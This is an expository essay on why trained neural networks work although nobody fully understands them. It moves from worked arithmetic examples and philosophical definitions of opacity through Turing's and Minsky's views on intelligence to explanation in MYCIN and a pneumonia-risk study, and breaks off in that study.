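# Machine-learning systems that work although nobody fully understands them

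## What it means that nobody understands a working network

In machine learning, a program gets its behaviour from examples or scores instead of rules written by a programmer. Most of what is now called artificial intelligence works this way, from classifiers that look for disease in X-ray images to chatbots, and much of it works very well. Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, a program that has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins, a high fraction of them very accurately. Its makers can read every number inside it, but Beisbart adds that even computer scientists struggle to say why such systems give the outputs they do, or why some of them perform so well on new data.

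Most of these systems are neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, adds its own offset and applies a simple fixed rule to the total. One common rule, max(0, z), leaves a positive total z unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. The units are arranged in layers. Numbers that describe an image or a sentence enter at one end, each layer's results feed the next, and the last layer gives the output. The name goes back to McCulloch and Pitts's simplified model of the biological neuron from 1943, but modern networks for language no longer draw on that biology (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*).

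For a given layout, a network's weights (a term that usually includes the offsets) determine everything it computes. Older models such as spam filters had hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers. Large language models have too many for anyone to choose by hand, with tens or hundreds of billions according to Søgaard's *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*.

### How training sets the weights

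Training automatically adjusts a network's weights to lower a measured error or raise a measured reward. In a network with a single weight w, for example, the error on its examples might be (w − 2)². Each training step multiplies the slope of the error at the current weight by a step size, here 0.25, and subtracts the result from the weight. The slope is 2(w − 2). If w starts at 0, the slope is −4, so the weight moves to 0 − 0.25 × (−4) = 1. The slope at 1 is −2, so the weight moves to 1.5, where the slope is −1, and then to 1.75. Each step halves the remaining distance to 2, and the error falls from 4 to 1, then to 0.25, then to 0.0625.

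The formula makes it obvious that the answer is 2, but the procedure doesn't use that fact. It would work equally well on an error that people could measure but had no formula for. At w = 0, they could try a weight slightly to either side and find an error of 4.41 at −0.1 and 3.61 at 0.1. The error falls by 0.8 over a distance of 0.2, which again gives a slope of −4. Whoever runs the procedure therefore needs a way to measure error but doesn't need any idea of the solution. Real training programs calculate the slopes instead of estimating them this way. They do it for every weight at once on a small batch of examples, then repeat with another batch, and eventually produce a list of numbers that work without an explanation of why any of them has the value it does.

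The error can come from several sources. In the simplest case, people supply examples with the right answers, such as scans with their diagnoses. In reinforcement learning, a procedure scores the outputs and makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) mentions that AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, was trained toward the broad target of winning the game, with no information about whether any single move was correct.

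A language model is a network trained to continue text. It takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The training text already contains the next word, so nobody has to label it. The error is large when the network gave the actual next word a low probability. Developers usually train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, so that it answers questions and carries out tasks.

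### A network whose numbers are all known

It is tempting to think that the trouble is simply one of access, and that anyone who could see all the weights would understand the network. A very small network shows what is wrong with this. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of them 0 or 1, and two units in the middle:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- output = h1 − 2 × h2

The design comes from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. Cinar and Gaussier teach from it in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)* (2020). There are only four possible cases.

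| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. The completed table also makes it clear how the network works. The unit h1 holds the number of inputs that are 1. The unit h2 stays at zero unless both inputs are 1, in which case the output subtracts two from the count in h1, leaving 0.

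None of this was visible in the weights, which are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1 and −2. Different weights could also have computed the same function. If we multiply the two weights into h1 by 4, making it max(0, 4x1 + 4x2), and divide its output weight by 4, the unit holds 0, 4, 4 and 8 in the four cases. The output takes a quarter of that, so every output is the same as before. Any positive number would work in place of 4, so infinitely many sets of weights give this one function. Reordering the units doesn't change the function either. Søgaard puts the number of equivalent arrangements of a layer of n units at n!, which exceeds 3.5 million for n = 10, and remarks that deciding whether two networks compute the same function can be hard.

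Conversely, networks that work differently can give the same outputs. Another network, with g1 = max(0, x1 − x2), g2 = max(0, x2 − x1) and output g1 + g2, agrees with the first in all four cases, but it compares the inputs instead of counting. Somebody who had only the table of inputs and outputs could not tell which of the two networks had produced it. Their outputs can differ for inputs outside the table. For inputs of 2 and 0, the counting network gives 0 and the comparing network gives 2.

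So a person can know the numbers in a network without knowing what they do, and can know what the network does on every tested case without knowing how. With two units, a minute of arithmetic is enough to work out both. It is not enough for a large network, and the length of the calculation is only part of the reason. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* considers a network that classifies images. Given the weights and a new image, one could in principle trace the response of each of its thousands of units and predict the classification. It would still be unclear why the network had classified the image successfully and how much each unit had contributed.

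### What opacity is, and to whom

Philosophers began to argue about this over computer simulations, before the discussion shifted mainly to neural networks. The standard starting point is Paul Humphreys's 2009 definition, under which a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that bear on what one can learn from it. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible ever to know them all. Humphreys had in mind simulations with too many computational steps for any human to examine each one.

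The definition makes opacity a relation between a system and somebody, and that part has lasted, but the phrase about relevant elements has been disputed. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, asks what counts as an element. If the elements are large chunks of the computation, they are few enough that a scientist may well know them all, and the simulation is then not opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Durán and Formanek had proposed a revised definition in 2018. As Beisbart reads it, a computation is opaque when nobody can check its correctness by hand. He accepts that simulations are opaque in this way but thinks the definition leaves something out. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

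Networks give good reason to agree with Beisbart here. A patient clerk could check every multiplication in a network of a few thousand weights, confirm that the output follows from them, and still have no idea why those weights distinguish cats from dogs. In the sense that matters for trained systems, then, a system is opaque to a person who lacks the knowledge needed to say why it gives the outputs it does. A system that people treat as known only by its inputs and outputs is called a "black box", but people dispute whether the term fits a network whose every weight can be inspected.

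If opacity is relative to a person, it can have different causes. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) lists three, taken from a 2016 paper by Jenna Burrell: secrecy, lack of technical skill, and the scale and complexity of the system.

Their example of secrecy is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. Its maker treats the algorithm as a trade secret. A judge cited its scores in justifying a six-year prison sentence for a defendant named Loomis, and neither Loomis nor his lawyer could see how the scores had been calculated. The program's documentation suggests that it is not especially complex, so the obstacle was largely the company's refusal to disclose it. In one of Creel's cases, a scientist who uses a ready-made software package from another discipline has access to the information but lacks the skill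 to follow it.

Scale is different because it makes a system opaque even to experts. Creel describes physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, who were considering deep learning (the training of networks with many layers) to sort collisions. The detectors register 600 million collisions a second, and the physicists can keep about 100 of them. A trained network would sort faster than the older software, but nobody could explain its decisions in terms of what made one collision interesting and another not. Some physicists called the prospect "a nightmare". A court order could end the secrecy around COMPAS, and a course might help the scientist with the borrowed package, but the physicists already had full access and all the relevant training. Müller makes the same distinction, calling opacity "shallow" when it affects only a system's users and "standard"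 when it affects analysts as well.

Creel sets aside secrecy and lack of skill and asks what skilled people can fail to know about a program. She identifies three things, and a person can know any one of them without knowing the others.

Transparency of the algorithm means knowing the general rule by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Programs made by genetic programming tend to lack it. The technique runs a large pool of candidate programs on a task, swaps and randomly alters pieces of the best ones, and repeats. The resulting program may be so long and unintuitive that people can read all of its code and still not know what rule it follows.

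Transparency of the code means knowing how the written program carries out its algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, knew what they wanted to calculate. But when they implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results, they found coding errors that their field had been unaware of.

Transparency of the run means knowing what happened when a program ran on one occasion, with particular data on a particular machine. For example, cosmic rays can flip stored bits in the electronics of telescopes on high-altitude balloons, corrupting their data. Reading the program would not reveal this corruption, because the program contains no error.

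With this scheme, we can say fairly precisely what people don't understand about a trained network. Creel notes that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that does the training and the one that training produces. People wrote the training algorithm and know how it works. At least in a smaller network, they can also trace how the code runs from input to output. But they lack an understandable description of the algorithm that training produced. For the two-unit network, that description was the sentence about counting the inputs and cancelling the count when both are 1. Doboszewski and Elder argue that, under the right conditions, it can be safe to rely on a system even without such a description.

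### Three questions inside one

People who ask why a network did something may want to know what in training produced the behaviour, what steps compute it, or why training succeeds at all. A slight change to the two-unit network separates these questions. The units h1 and h2 stay as they were, the output becomes h1 − v × h2, and training sets the weight v, starting from v = 0. Training uses three of the four cases, leaving out the one in which both inputs are 1. In those three cases h2 is zero, so v has no effect on the error, the slope is zero, and v never changes. The network ends up with no error on its training data, but for inputs 1 and 1 it gives 2 instead of 0.

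The network outputs 2 because its training data had no case with both inputs at 1, so v stayed at its starting value. This is an explanation by training, meaning one based on the data or rewards that produced a behaviour. The output can also be explained by mechanism, meaning by the steps the system computes. Here, the network adds its two inputs and multiplies the correction by zero. Both explanations are true and complete in their way, and a person could know either one without the other.

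Søgaard makes the same distinction. He calls a network training-opaque when experts cannot tell by inspection how its weights came from its training data, and inference-opaque when they cannot tell why it gives a certain output for a certain input. He compares two kinds of reason a doctor might give for a cancer diagnosis. The doctor can point to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or note that the patient's symptoms match those of past patients who had cancer.

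The two kinds of opacity also have different sources. Søgaard takes a small model agreed to be transparent, gives it one property of large networks, and checks whether it becomes opaque. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of if-then questions, is easy to follow when it has four branches, but nobody can hold one with millions of nested questions in mind. Size alone is therefore enough for inference-opacity, but not for training-opacity, because even in an enormous tree each number reflects some overall statistic of the data that is easy to compute. By contrast, two copies of the same untrained neural network will be influenced by different examples if they are trained on the same data in a different order, and Søgaard regards the existing methods for tracing an output back to particular training data as generally unreliable.

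Neither kind of explanation shows why trained networks often do well on new cases, which researchers call generalisation. In the example with v, every possible value fits the three training cases perfectly. If v had happened to start at 2, the network would have got the missing case right by chance, not because of anything in the data. With far more weights to set, one might expect training to leave a great deal to chance in this way, and to produce networks that fit their examples but fail on everything else. Beisbart is right to list generalisation separately from the puzzle about individual outputs, because a full account of one output would not explain it.

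People can explain why very simple systems work. The one-weight procedure works because its error has a single lowest point and each step halves the distance to it. There are also formal guarantees about what the perceptron, an early and very simple network, can learn. Creel notes that such results rarely apply to the deep networks that scientists and companies use.

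## From 1948: intelligence as what we respect but do not understand

The mathematician Alan Turing ended his 1948 report on machine intelligence for the National Physical Laboratory with a section called "Intelligence as an emotional concept". He wrote that the extent to which we regard something as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing's own properties (quoted in Proudfoot, 2022, *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*). If we can explain and predict its behaviour, or see little plan behind it, he argued, we are little tempted to imagine that it is intelligent. He added that two people could disagree about whether the same object was intelligent because one of them had found out its rules.

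Opacity depends on the observer, and Turing thought the appearance of intelligence did too. On his account, people are tempted to call a machine intelligent when they can tell that its behaviour follows a plan but can't work out how the plan works. They feel little temptation if they know the machine's rules or see no order in what it does.

Turing proposed a small experiment on this and said he had carried out a version of it. One person acts as a computer, choosing chess moves by following written rules with pencil and paper. A judge plays against both this "paper machine" and an ordinary human player. Turing reported that the judge may find it quite difficult to tell which is which. In 1950 he extended the game from chess to conversation on almost any topic, and that version became known as the Turing test.

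Proudfoot reads the test as making the observer's response part of the concept of intelligence, as some philosophers think it is part of the concept of colour or beauty. She rejects the usual reading, that the test defines intelligence by behaviour, partly because the game checks whether an interrogator makes the right identification, which would be a very poor way to measure the machine. In her view, a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator, meaning one who is not an expert on machines, in a game with no restriction on topics. This is only a sufficient condition, since Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail. Excluding experts fits the 1948 remark well, because an expert might recognise the rules and no longer be tempted to see intelligence in the machine. But if the expert disagrees with the layman because she knows more,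 it is hard to see why the layman's verdict should count.

Turing also expected that people might not understand the machines they built. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the conversational test, Turing (1950) wanted the definition of a machine to allow for one that works but that its engineers can't satisfactorily describe, because their method was largely experimental. Later in the paper he suggested that, instead of programming an adult mind, people might build a simple "child machine" and teach it. He wrote that the teacher would often be "largely ignorant" of what was happening inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which the user tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

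The remark about the teacher was part of Turing's answer to Ada Lovelace, who had written a century earlier that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, though he admitted that many of these surprises proved nothing, because he had done his calculations hurriedly and carelessly. But if a machine that had learned from examples did something interesting that nobody had anticipated, he said in a 1951 broadcast, he would be inclined to credit the machine with originating it, much as a teacher would credit a pupil.

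### Minsky's description

Marvin Minsky, who helped to found artificial intelligence as a field in the 1950s, was more suspicious of surprise. In a paper for a 1958 symposium on the mechanisation of thought, he treated surprise at a machine as something that reflects the observer's limits and fades when somebody explains the machine. The best-known version of this idea appears in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), his long survey of programs that searched, learned, planned and recognised patterns. Near the end, he asked whether the survey had left out intelligence itself. He wrote that, to him, the word was mostly a name for "the complex of performances which we happen to respect, but do not understand". What intelligence "really is" seemed to him more a question of aesthetics or dignity than a technical one.

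His main support for this came from looking inside programs. The high-level routines only decide which routine should run next. The low-level routines do the work, but they consist of loops and trivial operations. Minsky concluded that intelligence is not located in any single part. He still expected people to build programs with great problem-solving ability by combining many such parts.

One of the programs in his survey shows what he had in mind. The General Problem Solver, by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, had to derive one logical statement from another:

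- Start: S and (if not P then Q)
- Goal: (Q or P) and S

The program compares the two and finds S on the wrong side of the "and". It looks up "change position" in a table, finds a rule that swaps the two sides, and gets "(if not P then Q) and S". It compares again and finds an "if" where the goal has an "or". A rule listed under "change connective" turns "if not P then Q" into "P or Q". One more change of position gives "(Q or P) and S", which completes the proof.

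Somebody who saw only the first and last lines might think that the program had some grasp of logic, but the steps between them are comparisons and table entries. The two-unit network that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1 is similar, since neither unit detects that condition alone. The whole can still have an ability that its parts lack, and Minsky didn't claim otherwise. He warned against concluding that computers cannot think, because people's abilities might also come from parts that lack them. He thought that once we understood the structure of our own minds, they would seem less mysterious and we would lose some of our self-approval.

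Minsky compared this to "depth" in mathematics. A theorem seems deep until one really understands its proof, and then its content seems trivial. He added that a sense of wonder may remain about how anybody discovered the proof.

He came back to the idea twice in the 1980s. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982) he applied it to creativity, which he placed in the mind of the critic instead of the artist. The less we understand an artist's mind, the more creative the work seems. He thought people notice when others have ideas they lack, but take their own everyday ideas for granted, although they know just as little about where those come from. He also thought many sceptics had confused what is impossible for a machine with what is hard for us to imagine it doing.

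Minsky's later version is in his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). In a one-page section, *7.1 Intelligence*, he wrote that our minds contain processes that let us solve problems we consider difficult, and that "intelligence" is our name for whichever of those processes we don't yet understand. He compared the concept to "the unexplored regions of Africa", which disappear as soon as somebody explores them. Some people disliked a definition whose meaning would keep changing as psychology advanced, but Minsky replied that this was exactly how it ought to be.

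### Whether a machine does only what it is told

Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer, wrote a program that learned to play checkers, and reported in 1959 that such a program could learn to play better than its author. Yet in a letter to *Science* in September 1960, he rejected the idea that machines think or have a will. He was answering the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had warned that learning machines might escape their makers' control. Samuel argued that, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in. He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from the programmer's by rules that the programmer also supplied.

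Minsky answered in a footnote to the 1961 paper. He accepted that a reliable computer does only what it is instructed to do, but denied that the programmer must therefore know what will happen. A programmer may set up an evolving system whose limits are unclear to him and "possibly incomprehensible". Similarly, mathematicians who write down axioms don't automatically know all the consequences.

Chess is an example of this gap. The rules fit on a page or two, and they already determine whether White can force a win, Black can, or each side can force at least a draw, but nobody knows which. Minsky estimated that a complete search would involve about 10^120 move choices, and thought that even a computer built from all the particles in the galaxy would take impossibly long. So everything about the game can follow from what its inventors put in without anyone knowing what follows.

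Samuel and Minsky were therefore arguing partly about different things, since Samuel's claim was about where the behaviour comes from and Minsky's was about what the programmer knows. Minsky seems clearly right about what the programmer knows, and his point applies more strongly to a trained network, whose makers never wrote down the rule it follows. But he didn't show that any machine thinks, and he conceded that machines had not yet shown much intelligent activity. He accused Samuel of assuming the conclusion he was trying to prove, that machines have no minds.

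He also concluded too quickly that the programmer's lack of full knowledge meant a lack of full responsibility and credit. This is plausible for credit, but often not for responsibility, since we may blame people more for releasing something when they knew that they didn't know what it would do.

The 1982 essay has a more practical reply to the claim that computers do only what people tell them. Early programs were lists of commands to carry out in order, and programmers had to imagine every step. The General Problem Solver let a programmer supply rules of the form "if there is a difference of kind D, try method M", without knowing when each rule would apply or which would succeed. Minsky observed that a program that remembered its own past would take this further, because the programmer would know little about the situations it might meet or what it might remember from earlier ones. He thought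 that at that point it makes no sense to say that computers do only what they're told. This overstates the case a little. The claim still makes sense as Samuel meant it, but we can no longer learn much from it about what the machine will do.

### The prediction about brain-like networks

Despite this reply to Samuel, Minsky had little confidence in systems that nobody designs in detail. In another footnote in the 1961 paper, he explained why he had left out networks modelled on the brain. He wrote that people who worked on these networks wanted to find out how much a machine could do with very little initial structure, while people in artificial intelligence wanted to use everything they knew to build the most powerful systems they could. He expected that in problem-solving power the networks "will never threaten to compete" with more deliberately designed programs, though they might supply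 useful components.

The same paper gives a technical reason for doubt. Minsky described "hill-climbing", which follows a slope as network training does, but goes up to raise a score instead of down to lower an error. He liked that the sampling needed to find a direction grows only in proportion to the number of values being adjusted. He worried less about getting stuck on a small hill when there was a higher one elsewhere than about having no slope to follow. On hard problems, he wrote, a small change usually makes either no difference or a very large one, so the landscape consists mostly of flat "mesas" where small steps lead to aimless wandering. The weight v in the earlier training example sat on such a mesa. Minsky doubted that hill-climbing, or any other single simple mechanism, would produce an efficient and general problem solver.

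He was still unimpressed by neural networks three decades later. In *Logical vs. Analogical*, an essay from around 1990, he wrote that they "learn a bit" but showed few signs of becoming smart, while programs that worked with explicit symbols were shrewd from the start but lacked common sense. The prediction failed when trained networks overtook designed programs at one task after another from 2012 on.

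The failure was about engineering, so it doesn't refute the description of intelligence, which is about the word. But it does change who lacks the understanding. The General Problem Solver might mystify its audience, but Newell, Shaw and Simon could explain every step, and anyone who asked them could stop being part of the "we" in "we do not understand." No author already has such an explanation for a large trained network, so the mystery can't be resolved as easily.

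### Does the description hold up?

Minsky's remark is about how people use the word "intelligence". It doesn't imply that everything we respect but don't understand is intelligent. Doctors rely on general anaesthetics every day and respect what they can do, and scientists still dispute exactly how they cause unconsciousness, but nobody calls them intelligent. A large neural network before training meets only one of the two conditions. Its weights are random, and it is about as hard to read as a trained network, but it can't do anything worth respecting.

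Minsky recognised part of this problem. In the 1986 book, he has an imaginary critic ask whether coral animals are intelligent, given that they build structures larger than the pyramids. He answers that no individual animal solves a problem, just as each bird exploits a way of flying that evolution found. The critic then asks whether evolution must be intelligent. Minsky says no, because people also use the word to emphasise speed and efficiency, and evolution is too slow.

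These replies are sensible, but they rely on much more than respect and a lack of understanding, because they require an individual that solves the problem reasonably fast. On the same page, Minsky also says that he uses the word "intelligence" in the book as people usually do, to mean "the ability to solve hard problems". A system that solves hard problems in a way we fully understand is intelligent in this ordinary sense, but under his definition by ignorance it stopped being intelligent when we understood it, although nothing about it had changed.

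The ordinary meaning of "intelligence" seems better when people want to know what a machine can do. James Slagle's 1961 program solved symbolic calculus problems and, according to Minsky, got an A on an MIT exam. It knew only about 100 facts, including some about how to tell which of two problems was probably easier. Learning this may make the program less impressive, but it doesn't change which problems the program can solve.

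Daniel Bobrow's 1965 program STUDENT is an even clearer case. It solved some algebra problems stated in English. One of Minsky's examples goes roughly like this. Bill's father's uncle is twice the age of Bill's father. In two years, the father will be three times as old as Bill. Their three ages now add up to 92. How old is Bill? If Bill's age is b and his father's is f, the second sentence gives f + 2 = 3(b + 2), so f = 3b + 4, and the uncle's age is twice that, or 6b + 8. The three ages add up to 10b + 12. Setting this equal to 92 gives b = 8.

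STUDENT turned algebra word problems into equations and solved them without understanding the sentences, although students usually find the translation harder than the algebra. The program had no information about what an uncle is, and detected only that the phrase "Bill's father's uncle" resembled "Bill's father". It didn't connect "age" or "old" with time. It relied on a couple of hundred facts about words, such as that "is" usually means "equals", and these were enough to produce the right answer some of the time.

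Most readers probably think less of STUDENT at this point, as Minsky's description predicts. Their lower estimate may also be correct, because someone who knows the tricks can see that the program would fail if a problem used "is" in another sense. The explanation removes some mystery, but it also shows how far the ability extends. Minsky's description doesn't separate these two effects. In a reworded reprint of the 1982 essay, Minsky asked instead whether what we call meanings might themselves be clever bags of tricks. Perhaps they are, but a system with several hundred thousand tricks could still do far more than one with several hundred.

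Respect also probably doesn't always fade with understanding, even in mathematics. People who completely understand Euclid's short proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers still admire it. If you multiply any finite list of primes together and add 1, the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime on the list, so its prime factors must all be missing from the list. For 2, 3 and 5, the result is 31, which is itself a new prime. The mathematician G. H. Hardy chose this proof in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) as a model of mathematical beauty, partly because almost any reader could follow it.

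Minsky could fairly reply that people call Euclid, or whoever found the proof, intelligent rather than the proof itself, and that they don't understand how that person came up with it. This is the wonder about discovery that Minsky had set aside in brackets. But if this defence always worked, no evidence could count against his description of intelligence. A fairer test would use a case in which people can explain the discovery as well as the result. The 1956 logic program by Newell, Shaw and Simon found some proofs that Minsky called rather novel, and every step of its search could in principle be recorded. If mathematicians read the whole record and still thought the program had been clever, the description would be wrong about them.

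### What happens when people learn how a system works

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, which he described in 1966, is the standard example of a program that impresses people until they see how it works. In its best-known form, it imitates a psychotherapist. It scans a typed sentence for keywords, picks the one with the highest rank, and matches the sentence to a pattern for that keyword. For example, "It seems that you hate me" matches the pattern of any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". The program puts the words between "you" and "me", here just "hate", into a ready-made reply, "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it makes a vague remark or returns to something the person typed earlier. The role of therapist was a clever choice because a therapist can ask basic questions, about a boat trip for example, without seeming ignorant of the subject.

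Weizenbaum began his paper by writing that once somebody explains a program plainly enough, its magic crumbles and the observer thinks "I could have written that". He wanted his readers to go through this change with ELIZA. But he described a contrary case in his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*. His secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months and surely knew it was only a program. After a few exchanges with it, she asked him to leave the room.

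The story doesn't quite contradict Minsky, because the secretary may have known that ELIZA was a program without knowing its rules. It does show that knowing one is dealing with a machine may not be enough to dispel the impression of intelligence. Weizenbaum took no measurements before and after his explanation, so ELIZA illustrates the claim without testing it.

Researchers in the field have long complained of a similar "AI effect," in which people stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with the saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Minsky gave an example from his own laboratory, where his student T. G. Evans finished a program in 1964 that reasoned by analogy about geometric figures. Minsky recalled that some critics seemed to argue that this kind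 of reasoning couldn't be so important if a machine could do it. Another complained that the program, at about 60,000 instruction words, was too complicated to be the basis of an interesting psychological theory.

This supports Minsky less than it seems to, because in Tesler's version people stop using the word "intelligent" when a machine succeeds, whether or not anybody has explained how. For programs of the 1960s, success and explanation nearly always came together, because somebody had to understand a method before they could program it. A trained network can succeed without anybody understanding how. If people drop the word only once a method is explained, they should keep calling such a network intelligent after it masters a task, but they should stop if success alone is enough.

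Some evidence suggests that news of success has an effect of its own. Santoro and Monin, in *The AI Effect* (2023), found that people who had learned about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes as more essential to being human. This fits Minsky's suspicion that dignity is involved. But the finding concerns people's views of humans, which could change without changing their opinion of any machine.

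The arguments about language models are harder to sort. People who deny that these models are intelligent often say that they only predict the next word. This explains what the models are trained to do, but not how they do it. Even a partial explanation, it seems, can make a system look less intelligent. We should be wary of this effect, because a mystery can seem solved while most of the mechanism is still unknown.

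The most direct recent evidence on knowledge and wonder comes from a marketing paper, *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), which combined data from different countries with six further studies. People with lower AI literacy were typically more open to using AI, the opposite of what people in four surveys had expected. Those with lower literacy were also more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe at what it did. Differences in how magical people found AI statistically accounted for the link between lower literacy and receptivity, which was strongest for tasks that seemed to call for distinctly human qualities.

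Turing and Minsky would have predicted roughly this pattern, except that opinions about how capable AI is did not explain the link. People who knew less about AI tended to feel more awe, which is closer to Minsky's "respect" than to a judgement that a system can solve hard problems. People might lose the awe and keep the judgement. The design also limits conclusions about cause, because people who know a lot about AI differ from others in many ways. To find out what an explanation does, researchers have to give one to some people and withhold it from others.

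Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) did this in *Improving Robot Transparency*. In one experiment, 45 people watched a small robot move around and search for humans, and some of them also saw a live display of the robot's decision-making. The people with the display gave considerably more accurate accounts of what the robot was doing. On average, they rated its intelligence about the same as the other group did, although on Minsky's description they should have rated it lower. They were also more likely to say that the robot was thinking. The study was small and the robot was simple, and a display labelled with goals and actions may itself suggest thought.

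## From the 1970s: asking a system for the reasons behind one decision

Doctors who get advice from a program usually want the reasons for that advice, not a general account of the program. MYCIN was one of the first programs that could give such reasons. A group at Stanford University built it in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind serious infections and recommend drugs. It used several hundred if-then rules that its makers had collected from medical experts. While it was asking about a patient, the doctor could type WHY to see why a question mattered, or HOW to see how the program had reached a conclusion.

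*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program prints what it has established so far, which is that the organism is gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen. Then it prints the rule it is trying to apply: if the infection did not start in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. The doctor types WHY again and learns that another rule needs the family to identify the exact organism. When the doctor types HOW and the number of the line about oxygen, the program shows Rule 27, which it had used to reach that conclusion. When the doctor does the same for the staining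 test, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

These replies were fairly easy to produce because of how MYCIN worked. It started from a goal, such as identifying the organism, and looked for rules that could settle it. Each condition in such a rule became a further goal, which the program settled by trying more rules or by asking the doctor. It stored these goals, rules and questions as a tree. It answered WHY by moving up the tree, from a question to the rule and goal behind it, and HOW by moving down. The rules used only 60 basic building blocks, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule.

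An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the output, rather than just a plausible reason for it. MYCIN's explanations were faithful almost automatically because they came from a record of the rules that had produced the advice.

William Clancey, one of MYCIN's developers, discovered how much its rules left out when he tried to use them for teaching. His tutoring program, GUIDON, presented the rules to medical students, on the assumption that rules from experts would make sense to learners. One rule was not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. In his 1983 article, which appears in edited form as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey pointed out that a student could ask for this rule and get it, but the reason for it was nowhere in the program. The drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.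 Wallis and Shortliffe mention a similar gap in a rule for combining two antibiotics against a dangerous infection. The rule did not include the fact that the drugs work better together.

Some of MYCIN's behaviour had no medical reason. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, and this was often why it asked one question before another. A rule about alcoholism first checked that the patient was over 17 because the rule's author assumed that children aren't alcoholics, but in the rule this check looked the same as a medical criterion.

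Clancey found that physicians very often couldn't justify rules that they believed and followed. The steps between the evidence and the conclusion are the same for every patient, so an experienced doctor doesn't need to go through them. An explanation also has no obvious stopping point, since explaining the tetracycline rule soon involves chemical bonding. Clancey thought that people are satisfied when an explanation connects with something they already understand. Medical students used to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Research later discredited this account, but it remained a good way to remember the rule.

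An explanation can therefore satisfy people and even help them while being false, or be faithful without helping them judge whether the advice is sound. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey wrote that people would now call his justifications for rules "post-hoc design rationales". They help others see why somebody wrote a rule and help them improve it, but they don't prove that it is correct.

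### The pneumonia study

When a program learns a rule from data, nobody writes down a reason for the rule, and there may not be a good one. In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh wanted to find pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home, which would save money and be more comfortable for the patients. They trained several kinds of model to predict who would die. One dataset, from the records of 78 American hospitals, covered 14,199 adults with pneumonia, about 11% of whom died. They trained the models on 9,847 of these patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

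*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the most accurate models were neural networks. The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset the network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors.

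On the 14,199 patients, the network led by only about 0.02. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on these patients by the share of deaths among those each model predicted would survive, a measure closer to the doctors' purpose. All eight had error rates within 1% of one another. When the models predicted survival for about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of that group had died. The accuracy the team stood to lose by giving up the network therefore depends a good deal on the dataset and the measure.

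Another method in the study learned if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of a rule that predicts high risk when systolic blood pressure is below 60. Caruana and colleagues report that, on one of the datasets, the method also learned a rule predicting that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

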